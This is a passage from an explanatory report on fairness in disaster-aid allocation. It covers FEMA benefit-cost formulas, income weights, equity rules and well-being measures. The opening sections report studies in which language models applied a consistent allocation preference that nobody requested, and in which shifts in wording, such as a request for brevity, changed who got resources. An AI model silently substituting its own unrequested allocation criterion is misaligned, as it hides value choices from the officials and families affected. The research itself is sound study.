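Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested how 20 language models share out opportunities. In each of 63 simulations, a model assigned a series of tasks to 12 recipients, which were themselves smaller language models of varying ability. Giving most tasks to the ablest recipients produced more correct answers for the computing cost, while spreading them around was more equal. The researchers measured equality as 1 minus the *Gini coefficient*, a standard index of inequality, so that 1 means everyone gets the same. They multiplied this by the ratio of correct answers to costs to get an overall score. They also tried some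 simple rules that need no language model:

| Who assigns the tasks | Equality | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: choose among the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best language model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
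| GPT-5-High, the worst language model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean utilitarian, favoring total output over equality. Every model shared the tasks less equally than random choice. But the most efficient model reached only 69.46, a little over half of what a simple rule achieved, so the models weren't very good at maximizing output either. Fifteen of the 20 had a lower overall score than random choice. This may be partly because some of the strongest chat models relied on the ratings they were given for each recipient at the start, even when later results contradicted them.

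Small changes to the instructions also changed who got the tasks. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. They also tried threatening penalties for inequality and promising rewards for equal shares on ten models. Each raised equality by 0.08 on average but reduced efficiency.

The benchmark differs from disaster aid in that none of the recipients had lost a home or was poorer than the others. It also doesn't test whether language models favor expensive property, and developers have released newer models since then. The results are still relevant to disaster aid because they show that a model can apply a consistent preference that nobody requested, and that an unrelated instruction, such as a request to be brief, can change that preference.

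In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) studied how models judge fairness. Each model played one of four people dividing ten items and judged its own share, in the same cases that 150 human participants had seen. The researchers asked some participants whether their share was acceptable and others whether they wanted to swap it for someone else's.

The standard the models used to judge a share depended largely on the question. When three models were asked whether a share was acceptable, their written reasoning often compared it with a quarter of the total value or checked whether anyone else had a better one. When they were asked about swapping, the reasoning was mostly about what they would gain. The main exception was when nobody had a better share, which the models usually cited whatever the question was. Written reasoning may not fully reflect how a model reaches its answer,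 but the answers changed too. DeepSeek-R1 judged 25 percent of shares fair when asked if they were acceptable and 46 percent when offered a swap. Among humans, the figure fell from 73 to 31 percent.

Most of the models were also stricter than people. They nearly always accepted an *envy-free* division, in which nobody prefers another person's share, but accepted compromises less often than humans did. This could be a problem for house elevations, which can't be divided. If 200 families apply and the state can afford to elevate only 100 houses, every possible plan will leave 100 families envying the other 100.

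Replacing the pirates' treasure in the original scenario with disaster-relief supplies made little consistent difference. But Han and colleagues did not vary how much each person needed the items, so the study can't show how a model would weigh House B's lower income against House A's larger loss.

The wording of the request could matter a great deal in a real program. Without mentioning property values, an official who asks which applications are the best investment may get a list based on avoided damage, which favors House A. Another who asks which families most need help, also without mentioning property values, may get a list based on income, which favors House B. Anyone can look up FEMA's formula and dispute it, but a standard that depends on the wording of a prompt may leave no record unless the agency keeps the prompt. Han and colleagues recommend asking a model to report the criterion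 it used along with its recommendation.

### What agencies and charities use now

There is little evidence that deployed disaster systems have inherited a bias toward expensive property. The best-documented case of a biased label in a working system is the hospital software. In disaster aid, the software that most clearly brings property values into federal decisions is FEMA's BCA Toolkit, which computes a published formula and is not trained on data.

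FEMA's machine-learning system for assessing damage informs decisions but does not set awards. The agency first deployed it in 2022, according to the OECD's *Geospatial Damage Assessments (GDA) model*. Within 72 hours of a disaster, the system uses aerial and satellite images to give officials an early estimate of how many buildings were damaged and how badly. FEMA's *Geospatial Damage Assessment Outputs* describes its purpose as situational awareness and faster recovery planning. It could still affect who gets help early. According to FEMA officials in GovCIO Media's *How Geospatial Imaging and IT Inform FEMA's Disaster Response*, the agency uses aerial images to decide where to prioritize resources and where to open centers for survivors to register for aid.

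Drones provide similar information in more detail. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) describes a system that researchers deployed after Hurricanes Debby and Helene to show emergency managers where the damage was. Carnegie Mellon University reports on models trained on drone images of more than 21,700 buildings from ten disasters. People labeled each building's damage, from none to total. The models can assess a new area in under ten minutes.

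These labels largely avoid the problem of price. If a flood destroys House A and House B, both belong in the highest damage class, although House A costs four times as much to rebuild. The labels could even be fairer than HUD's dollar cutoffs. If wind damages the same share of each house, those cutoffs can count House A and leave out House B, but a model that sees two similarly damaged roofs should put both houses in the same class. The bias toward expensive houses would return if an analyst estimated losses by multiplying each class by the building's value. Images can also miss some damage, such as a foot of water in a house with an intact roof.

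GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty, now uses two tools developed with Google to help decide who gets money after a disaster. It distributed $9.5 million in earlier disaster pilots but found the process too slow, partly because staff enrolled survivors in person. One tool, Skai, compares images from before and after a storm to estimate damage to buildings. The other, Delphi, overlays the results on poverty maps to find poor areas with heavy damage. After Hurricane Ian in 2022, the charity used the tools to help nearly 3,500 residents of three Florida counties, according to Communications of the ACM.

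Fortune (2024) reported that GiveDirectly planned to pay $1,000 each to nearly 1,000 households after Hurricanes Helene and Milton. The payment was the same whatever a family's home was worth, and renters could receive it too. The charity's software identifies damaged buildings, as FEMA's does. GiveDirectly combines the results with poverty data instead of property values, so the technology doesn't require a property-value objective.

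The method can still miss poor families, even in neighborhoods the software correctly identifies. CBS News explains that GiveDirectly contacted households through Propel, an app for managing food benefits, so families who didn't use the app could be left out. The program was also small, at just under $1 million, compared with the $3.2 billion in FEMA household aid after recent disasters.

The same priorities can work without much technology. GiveDirectly's *Donate to Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa* lists poverty, storm damage and a lack of other aid as the reasons for choosing five communities, criteria that staff could apply with a map and a list.

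Governments may be moving closer to using AI to allocate resources. FEMA describes a pilot that uses generative AI to help communities write hazard mitigation plans, which they need to receive several kinds of grants. This could help small towns that lack the staff to write a plan. But if the AI suggests which projects to include, it could influence what a town applies for before anyone calculates a benefit-cost ratio. StateScoop reports that the Markle Foundation, Aspen Digital and RAND are also looking for practical uses of AI in state and local emergency management, including resource allocation.

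Agencies could also adopt a property-value objective by using models built for insurers. Soden and colleagues note that insurers use disaster risk models to set premiums, while governments use them to plan infrastructure and prioritize aid. An insurer needs a prediction in dollars because it pays claims in dollars. If an agency used the insurer's score to rank neighborhoods for help, House A would again count four times as much as House B, and the agency might not realize that it had chosen an objective.

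## Weighting benefits by income

An agency can keep the benefit-cost formula but reduce its bias toward expensive houses by using a *distributional weight*, a multiplier that makes a dollar of benefit count for more when it goes to a poorer person. FEMA added such weights to its software in 2024. At a 7 percent discount rate, they would make House B eligible for an elevation but wouldn't rank it ahead of House A, because FEMA raised the benefits counted for poorer areas without lowering those for richer ones.

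### Where the weight comes from

Economists usually derive the weight from an *isoelastic utility function*, which relates a person's well-being *u* to their income *y*:

*u*(*y*) = *y*^(1 − *η*) / (1 − *η*)

The *elasticity of marginal utility*, *η* (eta), measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. The extra dollar's value is the slope of the function, *y*^(−*η*), so a 1 percent rise in income reduces that value by about *η* percent. When *η* is 1, the function becomes the logarithm that an earlier section used to compare the two families' losses.

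The weight compares the value of a dollar to someone with income *y* and its value to someone with the national median income, *Y*:

*w* = *y*^(−*η*) / *Y*^(−*η*) = (*Y* / *y*)^*η*

For a household with half the national median income, a dollar of benefit counts as $2 if *η* is 1 and about $2.64 if *η* is 1.4. If *η* is 0, every dollar counts the same, as in an ordinary benefit-cost analysis.

Suppose that building values rise in proportion to income, so that *V* = *k* × *y*. This is true of the two houses, since each building is worth 2.5 times its area's median income. The weighted value is then

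*V* × *w* = *k* × *Y*^*η* × *y*^(1 − *η*)

At *η* = 1, the last term equals 1 at any income, so the weight exactly cancels the bias toward the richer area. When *η* is above 1, the exponent is negative and the poorer area counts for more. At 1.4, a dollar in House B's area counts about seven times as much as a dollar in House A's, which more than offsets House A's fourfold larger losses.

A lower elasticity would remove the bias if building values rise more slowly than income. For example, if families with twice the income had buildings worth only 50 percent more, an elasticity of about 0.6 would be enough.

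The weight treats every dollar of a loss as equally harmful. This is accurate for small losses, but in a large one, each further dollar does more harm than the last. If *η* is 1.4 and a family must absorb a loss of 80 percent of its income in a single year, the function implies almost three times as much harm as the weight does. The weight therefore understates the harm of large, sudden losses to families without savings or credit.

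### FEMA's 2024 method

FEMA and the White House budget office formed a working group in February 2022 to consider weights for mitigation grants. FEMA's *Interim Distributional Weights Methodology Report* (2024) introduced them that May, and FEMA's *Distributional Weights Methodology Report* (2024) refined them in November. The formula is

weight = (national median household income / local median household income)^1.4

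The working group chose 1.4 using estimates from happiness surveys, insurance and people's willingness to trade present income for future income. At first, "local" meant the census tract. The November version used the block group, a smaller area within a tract, to measure local incomes more precisely.

The weight applies only to the building replacement value. The software looks up the stored weight for the address and multiplies it by the floor area and the rebuilding cost per square foot. In FEMA's example, a 2,000-square-foot building is in a block group in Dearborn Heights, Michigan, where the median household income in 2022 was $53,611. The national median was $75,149, so the weight is

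(75,149 / 53,611)^1.4 ≈ 1.6

At the default cost of $100 per square foot, the building is worth $200,000, and the weight raises this to $320,000. FEMA's May version, which used older income data for the surrounding tract, gave a weight of 1.5.

FEMA set a minimum weight of 1.0 and a maximum of 3.7, and rounded to the nearest tenth:

| Median household income of the block group | Weight |
|---|---|
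| $75,149 or more | 1.0 |
| $60,000 | 1.4 |
| $50,000 | 1.8 |
| $40,000 | 2.4 |
| $30,000 | 3.6 |
| Under about $29,800 | 3.7 |

Without the cap, the block group with the lowest median income, $2,579, would have had a weight of 112.3. The cap affected about 4 percent of block groups, which held 3 percent of the population. It also reduced the help for very poor places that were less extreme, such as a block group with a median income of $20,000, which would otherwise have had a weight of 6.4.

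Survey estimates for such small areas can be unreliable. If the margin of error was more than half of the estimated income, FEMA used the tract's median instead, and then the county's if necessary. It used the state's median only for Loving County, Texas, which has 96 residents and is a single block group, so the tract and county figures were no more reliable.

FEMA left the other benefits unweighted. The working group found that many of them already had an implicit weight, because FEMA uses the same average value for everyone. An hour of lost work, for example, has the same value whatever the worker earns. The group judged the remaining values too complicated to break down and reweight.

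The weights could not make every expensive project pass. In FEMA's November report, one example project saves the $200,000 building and costs $775,411, the most a buyout could then cost under the pre-calculated shortcut. Its benefit-cost ratio is only 0.93, even in a block group with a median income of $30,000. A similar project in the May report passed at a median income of $40,000, with a ratio of 1.2, because its assumed cost was $360,000.

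The weights affected benefits through the building value in the full analysis, so they did not help applicants who used the pre-calculated benefits. They had a greater effect for houses outside the mapped flood zones.

### The British precedent

FEMA described its approach as similar to the one in the *Green Book*, the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending. Both use the idea that a dollar or pound is worth more to someone with a lower income. FEMA's working group recommended comparing the median income of average taxpayers with that of the people a program helps, after adjusting for household size. FEMA instead used the unadjusted median for the neighborhood, because the Census Bureau publishes it.

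This shortcut ignores household size. A neighborhood of large families with a median income of $60,000 gets the same weight as a neighborhood of people living alone on $60,000, although the families have to support more people on the same money.

### What the weights do to the two houses

House B is in an area with a median income of $40,000, so its weight is 2.4. House A's area has a median of $160,000. The formula alone would give it a weight of about 0.35, but FEMA's minimum raises this to 1.0. For an elevation at a 7 percent discount rate, the benefit-cost ratios are:

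| Method | House A | House B |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| FEMA's weights | 2.76 | 1.65 |
| The same formula without the minimum | 0.96 | 1.65 |

With FEMA's weights, House B passes the cost test. The weights lower the building value needed to justify the elevation in a neighborhood like House B's from about $145,000 to about $60,000. FEMA introduced the weights when its discount rate was 3.1 percent. At that rate, House B's ratio would have been 2.58 and House A's 4.30.

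FEMA set the minimum so that no project would score lower because of the weights. It reasoned that the ratio determines only whether a project is eligible, not its rank among eligible projects. This makes sense for an eligibility test. House A still qualifies, and the only effect on its owner is more competition for the same money.

The minimum doesn't work if an agency ranks projects by their weighted benefits. The state in the earlier example has 100 applications from houses like A and 100 from houses like B, and can elevate 100. With the minimum, elevating an A house has a weighted benefit of $248,000, compared with $149,000 for a B house, so the A houses still get all the money. Without the minimum, the weighted benefit for an A house falls to $86,000, and the B houses get all the money. A weight can reverse the ranking, but it won't make the state divide the money between the two groups.

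The minimum also leaves the original bias in place among areas above the national median. A neighborhood with a median income of $80,000 gets the same weight as one with $160,000, so a building worth twice as much still counts for twice as much.

Even an agency that doesn't rank projects may care about high benefit-cost ratios. In its March 2026 notice for BRIC, FEMA (2026) lists the total dollar value of expected benefits and the average ratio among its measures of the program's performance. FEMA notes that these measures don't determine which applications it selects, but if officials want the program to look successful, they have some reason to prefer House A, with or without FEMA's weights.

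For buyouts, where a home's value nearly cancels out, FEMA's weights would raise House B's ratio at 7 percent from 0.55 to 1.32 and leave House A's at 0.66. House B would be eligible and House A would not, even with the minimum weight. The weights therefore help poorer areas much more in buyouts than in elevations. This could add to the pressure on poorer families to leave while richer ones stay.

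### A test on New York City's buildings

Lockwood and colleagues (2024), in *Socioeconomic distributional impacts of evaluating flood mitigation activities using equity-weighted benefit-cost analysis*, applied income weights to residential buildings in New York City. They compared buyouts with retrofits, which meant elevating a building or altering it to reduce flood damage. According to Clase (2024), in *Disparities in the distribution of flood adaptation resources could be curbed*, Lockwood and colleagues calculated a separate benefit-cost ratio for each measure at each building, counting the flood damage the measure would avoid over 50 years. The projections assumed mid-range greenhouse gas emissions.

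Without income weights, the ratios were higher in richer census tracts and in those not classed as disadvantaged. Lockwood attributes this to higher property values, which make the avoided damage look larger, though this explanation fits retrofits better than buyouts. Weighting raised the ratios substantially in places such as the Bronx and Jamaica Bay.

Higher elasticity values directed more of the benefits to disadvantaged communities but reduced the total economic benefit of the investments. The study shows how weights could change the ratios but does not measure their effect on actual awards. Its findings apply most directly to an agency that uses ratios to set priorities.

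### What happened after April 2025

FEMA's method followed the budget office's 2023 circular, which Vought revoked on 8 April 2025. His memo did not mention FEMA's weights. That June, FEMA announced that it was working to align "all aspects" of its benefit-cost analysis with the new guidance and would keep updating the software. This suggests that FEMA intended to remove the weights, but the announcement gave details only about the discount rate.

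Later documents don't settle the question. FEMA's benefit-cost page describes the higher discount rate and the new pre-calculated benefits, but not the weights. ASFPM's *FEMA Rolls Back BCA Rates for Mitigation Projects* covers only the rate. ARRO Consulting's February 2026 training handout, *Benefit-Cost Analysis (BCA) and Technical Feasibility*, defines building replacement value as a cost per square foot, with no multiplier. But ARRO is independent of FEMA, and a short handout could easily omit a number that the software fills in automatically.

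Finding the weights on FEMA's website would not prove that they still apply either, because FEMA has listed the interim report on the weights alongside the 3.1 percent discount rate policy, which is no longer in force.

FEMA has probably stopped using the weights, but none of these documents confirms it. Anyone with the current software could check by entering an address in a poor neighborhood and seeing whether the building's value increases. Whether elevating House B passes the cost test depends on whether FEMA still uses the weights.

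Revoking the circular may not have forced FEMA to drop the income weights, since the RAND study concluded that the agency has some choice of method. But FEMA says its software follows the budget office's guidelines, so keeping the weights would have meant departing from its usual practice.

### How much depends on the elasticity

Researchers disagree about the elasticity, and critics can fairly ask why an official should choose 1.4 over 1 or 2. For the two houses, some conclusions are more sensitive to this choice than others. These are the elevation ratios at a 7 percent discount rate, without a minimum weight:

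| Elasticity | House A | House B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 1.4 | 0.96 | 1.67 |
| 2.0 | 0.61 | 2.43 |

House B's ratio at 1.4 is slightly higher here than before because FEMA rounds the weight down to 2.4.

House B passes the test at any elasticity above about 0.6, so people who disagree about the exact figure could still agree that it should be eligible. Its rank is less certain, because it comes first only if the elasticity is above 1. House A's failure is the least certain result, since House A passes at 1.3 and fails at 1.4. Without the minimum weight, a small error in the elasticity could exclude a worthwhile project, which is a good argument for keeping that minimum in an eligibility test.

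Part of the disagreement may be about what the elasticity means. The working group used evidence such as happiness surveys, which measure how much money matters to people. But FEMA also explains that the elasticity can represent society's aversion to income inequality. Happiness surveys can't determine how much inequality a society should accept, so better data would narrow the dispute but not end it.

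### Neighborhood averages

A neighborhood's median income can differ greatly from a particular household's income. Suppose a family earning $40,000 owns a house identical to House B in a block group where the median income is $80,000. Its weight is 1.0, so the elevation fails with a ratio of 0.69. If a family earning $160,000 owns the same kind of house as a holiday cottage in a block group with a median of $40,000, the weight is 2.4, and the elevation passes with a ratio of 1.65 unless other program rules exclude the cottage.

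With rented homes, the extra weight goes to the landlord's building, while FEMA gave none to the tenants' hotel costs or stress.

An abstract in the National Science Foundation's public archive describes a related failure in a town with repeated flooding. The researchers examined FEMA's approach to a federal initiative that directed money to disadvantaged census tracts. Ensuring that most benefits went to those tracts did not reduce risk for the most burdened households, and the projects cost more than they were worth. The initiative gave each tract a yes-or-no label instead of a graduated weight, so the study is only indirect evidence about FEMA's weights. Still, both methods can miss a poor household in a richer area.

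FEMA could ask applicants for household incomes, as many aid programs do. That would make the weights more accurate but add paperwork for towns that already struggle to apply. A grant also protects a house long after the owners whose incomes were counted have left. A neighborhood average seems reasonable for a levee or drainage project that serves hundreds of homes, but it is much less suitable for elevating a single house.

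A graduated weight at least avoids the sharp cutoff in FEMA's earlier offer of technical help. A drop in median income from $50,000 to $49,000 changes the weight only slightly.

### The cost in avoided damage

Weights can lead an agency to prevent less damage for the same money. If a state can afford to elevate only one house and chooses House B over House A, it gives up $186,000 of avoided damage in present value. Lockwood and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off across New York City.

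One thing the two sides disagree about is whether this is a loss to society. Without the minimum, House B's benefit is about $63,000 larger in weighted dollars. A critic who cites only the $186,000 assumes that a dollar matters equally to both families.

Elevating House B costs $90,000 and prevents only $62,000 of damage, so it also raises the same problem as the levee in the argument for cash payments. The weight doesn't make the elevation a better use of money than a cash grant, so the weight is useful only if officials can't offer cash or the elevation has benefits that the calculation leaves out.

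FEMA's method may also overstate House B's ratio because it weights the benefits but not the costs. If federal taxpayers pay the full $90,000, leaving the costs unweighted may be reasonable. But if the family pays a 25 percent share, that $22,500 comes from the same people whose benefits are weighted by 2.4. Giving their payment the same weight raises the cost to $121,500 and lowers the ratio from 1.65 to 1.23. House B still passes, but a project closer to the threshold could fail.

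### Hidden redistribution

Economists who would rather redistribute through taxes can also object that weighting hides redistribution in a technical formula. FEMA answered part of this objection by publishing the formula, the elasticity and the limits. Anyone could calculate a neighborhood's weight and dispute it more easily than they could dispute an official's private judgment.

The presentation was less transparent because FEMA called the weighted figure "Total Building Replacement Value" and defined it as the cost of replacing the building. The software displayed $320,000 for the Dearborn Heights building, which would cost $200,000 to rebuild. Someone who saw only the total could mistake it for a construction estimate. Reporting the weighted and unweighted ratios side by side would have avoided this confusion and shown which projects passed only because of the weight.

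Supporters of weights can also reply that counting every dollar equally is itself a value judgment. FEMA described it as standard practice, but setting the elasticity at 0 is as much a choice as setting it at 1.4. Few people would say that losing the same amount of money affects the two families equally.

A better argument for equal weights is that the unweighted ratio measures only efficiency, so officials can consider fairness separately. That can work when the ratio is one of several things they consider, but if a project needs a ratio of at least 1.0 to be eligible, House B would be rejected before anyone considered whether the result was fair.

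## Objectives built on need, people and fairness limits

Income weights adjust the dollar value of damage but still depend on it. An agency could instead rank homes by the share of their value that floods destroy, direct money to the places that rank worst on a hardship index, or count people instead of buildings. It could also keep maximizing avoided damage but limit how unequal the results can be. Researchers have tested all of these approaches in simulations, and some rules meant to protect disadvantaged people left them worse off than having no rule.

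### Ranking by risk burden

*Household risk burden* compares a household's expected loss with its means. The simplest version uses the value of the house:

burden = expected annual damage / value of the house

Houses A and B tie on this measure because each loses 5 percent of its building value in an average year. Pollack, Santamaria-Aguilar and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme example in *Funding rules that promote equity in climate adaptation outcomes*. A $500,000 house with 10 percent damage loses one dollar more than a $49,999 house that is destroyed, so it ranks first by dollar losses, but the cheaper house ranks far ahead by burden.

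They tested the measure in Gloucester City, New Jersey, one of the most distressed tenth of the state's cities. Many of its flood-prone households live outside FEMA's mapped flood zone and have no flood insurance. The city's plan called for $1 million to protect individual homes. The researchers modeled flooding from rain, rivers and the sea, estimated the yearly damage to each single-family house, and calculated how high it would pay to raise it. They then compared six rules for choosing which houses to elevate:

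- Three household rules ranked houses by net benefit, by how much an elevation would reduce the burden, or by the burden before any work.
- Three community rules also ranked houses by net benefit, but most of the benefit had to go to disadvantaged areas. Each rule used a different federal definition of disadvantage.

With $1 million, the household rule based on net benefit selected the most valuable house for elevation, worth $443,000, and left out the most burdened one, worth $109,000. The expensive house stood to lose about $84,000 a year, a burden of 19 percent of its value, and the cheaper one about $47,000, or 43 percent. The community rules also left out the most burdened house until the budget rose to $2.5 million. Three-quarters of FEMA's elevation grants are for about $1 million or less.

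Both burden rules rank the most burdened house first. They produced about as much total net benefit as ranking by net benefit, probably because a house that loses 43 percent of its value every year is worth protecting even if it is cheap. With budgets of $1 million to $3 million, only the burden rules reduced the inequality in burdens between cheaper and more expensive houses.

The results might be less favorable in a larger, more varied city. Ranking by burden alone also leaves out the cost of the work. A $20,000 cabin that loses 10 percent of its value a year would rank ahead of both House A and House B, but elevating it would cost $90,000 and prevent only about $25,000 of damage at a 7 percent discount rate.

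The value of a house can also be a poor guide to a family's means. The retired widow from an earlier section has the same 5 percent burden as the family in House A, although her expected loss equals her whole income. Dividing the loss by income would fix this, but officials often don't have the income data. Pollack and colleagues already needed flood maps with one-meter detail, which are hard to produce for the whole country.

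### How the Justice40 rule missed the flooded houses

One of the community rules came from Justice40, a Biden administration initiative that aimed to send 40 percent of the benefits of certain federal investments to disadvantaged communities. A census tract generally qualified as disadvantaged if it ranked at or above the 65th percentile nationally for low-income households and had at least one other serious burden, such as pollution. FEMA gave priority to applications that would send most of the benefit to these tracts. President Trump revoked Justice40 in January 2025.

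Only one tract in Gloucester City qualified. It ranked at the 90th percentile for one pollution burden and one transportation burden, but only at the 20th for flooding. It had few houses at risk, and none with a high burden. Another tract ranked at the 70th percentile for flooding and was the only one in the city with a history of redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in certain neighborhoods. It did not qualify because it ranked at the 59th percentile for low income.

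The rule also kept money from going outside the disadvantaged area. Suppose a state can pay for 100 elevations, and the applicants are 100 houses like A and ten like B, with all the B houses in the disadvantaged area. At a 3.1 percent discount rate, elevating the ten B houses brings about $970,000 of benefit. If most of the benefit must go to that area, the A houses together must get less than $970,000. Each A elevation brings $387,000 of benefit, so the state can elevate only two of them. It funds 12 elevations and can't use the money for the other 88.

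In Gloucester City, the town in the abstract from the previous section, elevating the houses in the qualifying tract cost more than it was worth, and the rule prevented funding for a highly burdened house elsewhere.

A map based on New Jersey's own definition of overburdened communities would have helped. That definition covered nearly all the households with a flood burden, but it left out the most burdened house.

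### What averages hide

A *vulnerability index* combines facts about an area's residents, such as income, age and housing, into a score or a yes-or-no label. Most of these facts are averages:

area's rate = sum of (each group's share of residents × that group's rate)

Suppose 4 percent of a tract's residents are Indigenous, and 20 percent of them are poor, compared with 10 percent of other residents. The tract's poverty rate is 10.4 percent, so the index barely reflects the fact that Indigenous residents are twice as likely to be poor.

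In *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids*, Pollack, Piansky and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one in the Gloucester City study, tested how much this matters. They used a synthetic power grid covering most of Texas. A utility can shut off dangerous power lines on days when wildfire risk is high, which causes outages, or it can bury them beforehand at about $7 million per mile. An optimizer chose which lines to bury with $1 billion, using weather and demand from five days in June 2021. Some versions reserved at least 40 percent of the budget, or of the reduction in outages, for tracts classed as vulnerable by either the Justice40 list or the Social Vulnerability Index.

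| How the optimizer chose lines | Unmet demand, all residents | Unmet demand, Indigenous residents |
|---|---|---|
| No lines buried | 1.22% | 2.52% |
| Fewest total outages | 0.33% | 0.97% |
| 40% of budget, Justice40 list | 0.35% | 1.07% |
| 40% of outage reduction, Justice40 list | 0.45% | 1.41% |
| 40% of budget, Social Vulnerability Index | 0.37% | 1.18% |
| 40% of outage reduction, Social Vulnerability Index | 0.37% | 0.88% |
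| Protect the worst-affected group | 0.49% | 0.75% |

Three of the four 40 percent rules left Indigenous residents with more outages than they would have had with no rule. When 40 percent of the outage reduction had to go to vulnerable tracts, Indigenous residents lost 1.41 percent of their power under one index but only 0.88 percent under the other.

Indigenous residents made up less than 5 percent of the population even in the tracts where their share was highest, so other residents largely determined each tract's score. One tract was at the 99th percentile for both wildfire risk and its Indigenous share, but near the middle for poverty, and neither index identified it as vulnerable. A version of the Justice40 list based on wildfire risk within Texas also missed that tract. Low-income residents had fewer outages than average before any lines were buried, so an index that relies heavily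 on income poorly predicted who would lose power.

The study itself averages across households. It assumes that every group served by the same connection point loses power in proportion to its share of the population, so its results can't show which homes lose power. Texas utilities also haven't historically used these shutoffs.

Even a good index directs money to a place, and the people who most need it may not be the ones who get it. In *Modeling Access Differences to Reduce Disparity in Resource Allocation*, Andrews, Ohannessian and Berger-Wolf (2024) studied this with COVID-19 vaccines. When supplies are very scarce, the disadvantaged residents of an area get about this share of them:

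share = *ηβ* / (*ηβ* + 1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the disadvantaged share of the population and *η* is how quickly disadvantaged people obtain the vaccine relative to others. This *η* is not the elasticity in the previous section. If half the residents are disadvantaged and they get vaccines half as fast as the others, they end up with a third of the supply. Disaster grants could follow the same pattern if poorer families in a priority area take longer to apply.

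### Counting people served

Counting people removes property value from the objective altogether. Nozhati, Ellingwood and colleagues (2018), in *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach to Community Recovery Management*, planned power repairs after a simulated magnitude 6.9 earthquake near Gilroy, California. One of their objectives was to serve 80 percent of residents as soon as possible:

minimize *n*, such that *h*(*n*) ≥ 0.8 × *P*

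*P* is the population and *h*(*n*) is the number of people served after *n* days. To count as served, a person needed power at home and at the food store where they shopped. A house with several residents therefore counted for more than an expensive house with one.

The optimizer reached the target in about 8 days, compared with about 30 for repairs in random order. Any competent utility should do better than random, so the improvement over actual practice would probably be smaller.

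The 80 percent target does not reward restoring power sooner to the remaining 20 percent. In Gilroy, which had 48,821 residents, the optimizer could leave nearly 9,800 people until last, probably those in thinly populated areas or at the end of badly damaged lines. Nozhati and colleagues also defined an objective that maximizes the average number of people served throughout the recovery, which gives some weight to everyone. But neither objective accounts for how much a person needs electricity, so someone who depends on a ventilator counts the same as someone who owns a generator.

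### Measuring lost well-being

In *Coverage or Intensity of Support?*, World Bank researchers Middelanis, Jafino and Kawasoe (2026) model how much a disaster hurts people through its effect on their spending. The model starts with damage to assets, which reduces affected households' income and leaves them with rebuilding costs. Their spending falls, though savings and aid can soften the drop. The model uses a utility function to estimate the harm from each drop in spending, then adds up the harm. A country's *well-being loss* is the uniform drop in income that would do the same total harm.

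The researchers set the elasticity at 1.5 in Middelanis, Jafino and colleagues, *Global Socio-economic Resilience to Natural Disasters*, close to FEMA's 1.4 for income weights. With that elasticity, the utility of spending *c* dollars in a year is

*u*(*c*) = −2 / √*c*

Imagine a country where every family spends $40,000 a year, and a flood leaves one of them with a $20,000 repair bill. If the family has no savings or credit and pays in one year, its spending falls to $20,000, and the loss of utility is

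2/√20,000 − 2/√40,000 ≈ 0.00414

If it can spread the bill over five years without interest, it spends $36,000 in each of them, and the total loss is

5 × (2/√36,000 − 2/√40,000) ≈ 0.00270

Taking one dollar from a family that spends $40,000 reduces its utility by 0.000000125. Dividing the family's utility loss by that figure converts it into an equivalent dollar loss spread thinly across the country. This is about $33,100 if the family pays at once and $21,600 if it spreads the cost. The same $20,000 of damage therefore does about 50% more harm when the family has to absorb it in a single year. An income weight would count the two cases equally, because the family's income and the damage are the same in both.

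Middelanis and colleagues estimate that disasters in 131 countries destroy $589 billion of assets in an average year and cause $1,143 billion in well-being losses, or $1.94 for every dollar of damage. They report that an earlier paper found that the poorest fifth of each country's people bear only 9 percent of asset losses but 33 percent of well-being losses.

Measuring well-being losses can favor projects that would rank last on avoided damage. Cash paid after a disaster prevents no damage to buildings, so it scores zero on an objective based on avoided damage. In the 2026 model, the most generous version of equal payments to everyone affected would avoid $282 billion of well-being losses a year. Each dollar of aid would avoid $4.85 of losses if everyone got the same payment, and $2.87 if payments were proportional to damage. These figures leave out administrative costs and mistakes in deciding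 who qualifies.

The choice of objective also affects where to build flood defenses. The World Bank argued in a report covered by Claims Journal (2017) that dikes and drains for poorer people would prevent less asset damage but bring larger gains in well-being. Hallegatte and Walsh (2019) found in *Measuring Natural Risks in the Philippines* that focusing on poverty or well-being changed which regions came first.

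This approach would be hard to use for choosing between two streets, because the 2026 model divides each country into ten income groups and treats everyone in a group as one typical household. It also assumes that households choose the recovery speed that is best for them and don't suffer another disaster while they recover. It doesn't count deaths, because it starts from damaged assets.

### Minimum shares and helping the worst-off first

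An agency that doesn't want to replace its objective can add a *fairness constraint*. One kind guarantees a group a minimum share *m*:

maximize total benefit, such that the group's benefit ≥ *m* × total benefit

How strict a required share is depends on whether it applies to spending or to avoided damage, though a press release could describe either rule as "40 percent for disadvantaged areas." In the earlier example, the state has 100 applications from houses like A, 100 from houses like B, and money for 100 elevations, and the discount rate is 3.1 percent. If 40 percent of the budget must go to B houses, the optimizer funds 60 A houses and 40 B houses. If 40 percent of the avoided damage must be in B houses, it has to fund 27 A houses and 73 B houses, because elevating a B house avoids only a quarter as much damage as elevating an A house.

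Another approach, *max-min fairness*, helps the worst-off first. In the Texas study, this meant minimizing the highest outage rate of any racial or ethnic group. Indigenous residents' unmet demand fell from 0.97 to 0.75 percent, the best result in the table, but the rate for all residents rose from 0.33 to 0.49 percent.

Some of that increase was unnecessary. When Pollack, Piansky and colleagues combined the max-min objective with a 40 percent rule based on the Social Vulnerability Index, Indigenous residents still lost 0.75 percent, but the overall rate was only 0.45 percent and every other racial or ethnic group did better. A max-min objective scores plans only by the result for the worst-off group, so two plans can tie even if one is worse for everyone else. Agencies can avoid this by breaking ties in favor of the plan with the lowest total outages.

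### What fairness costs in a power grid

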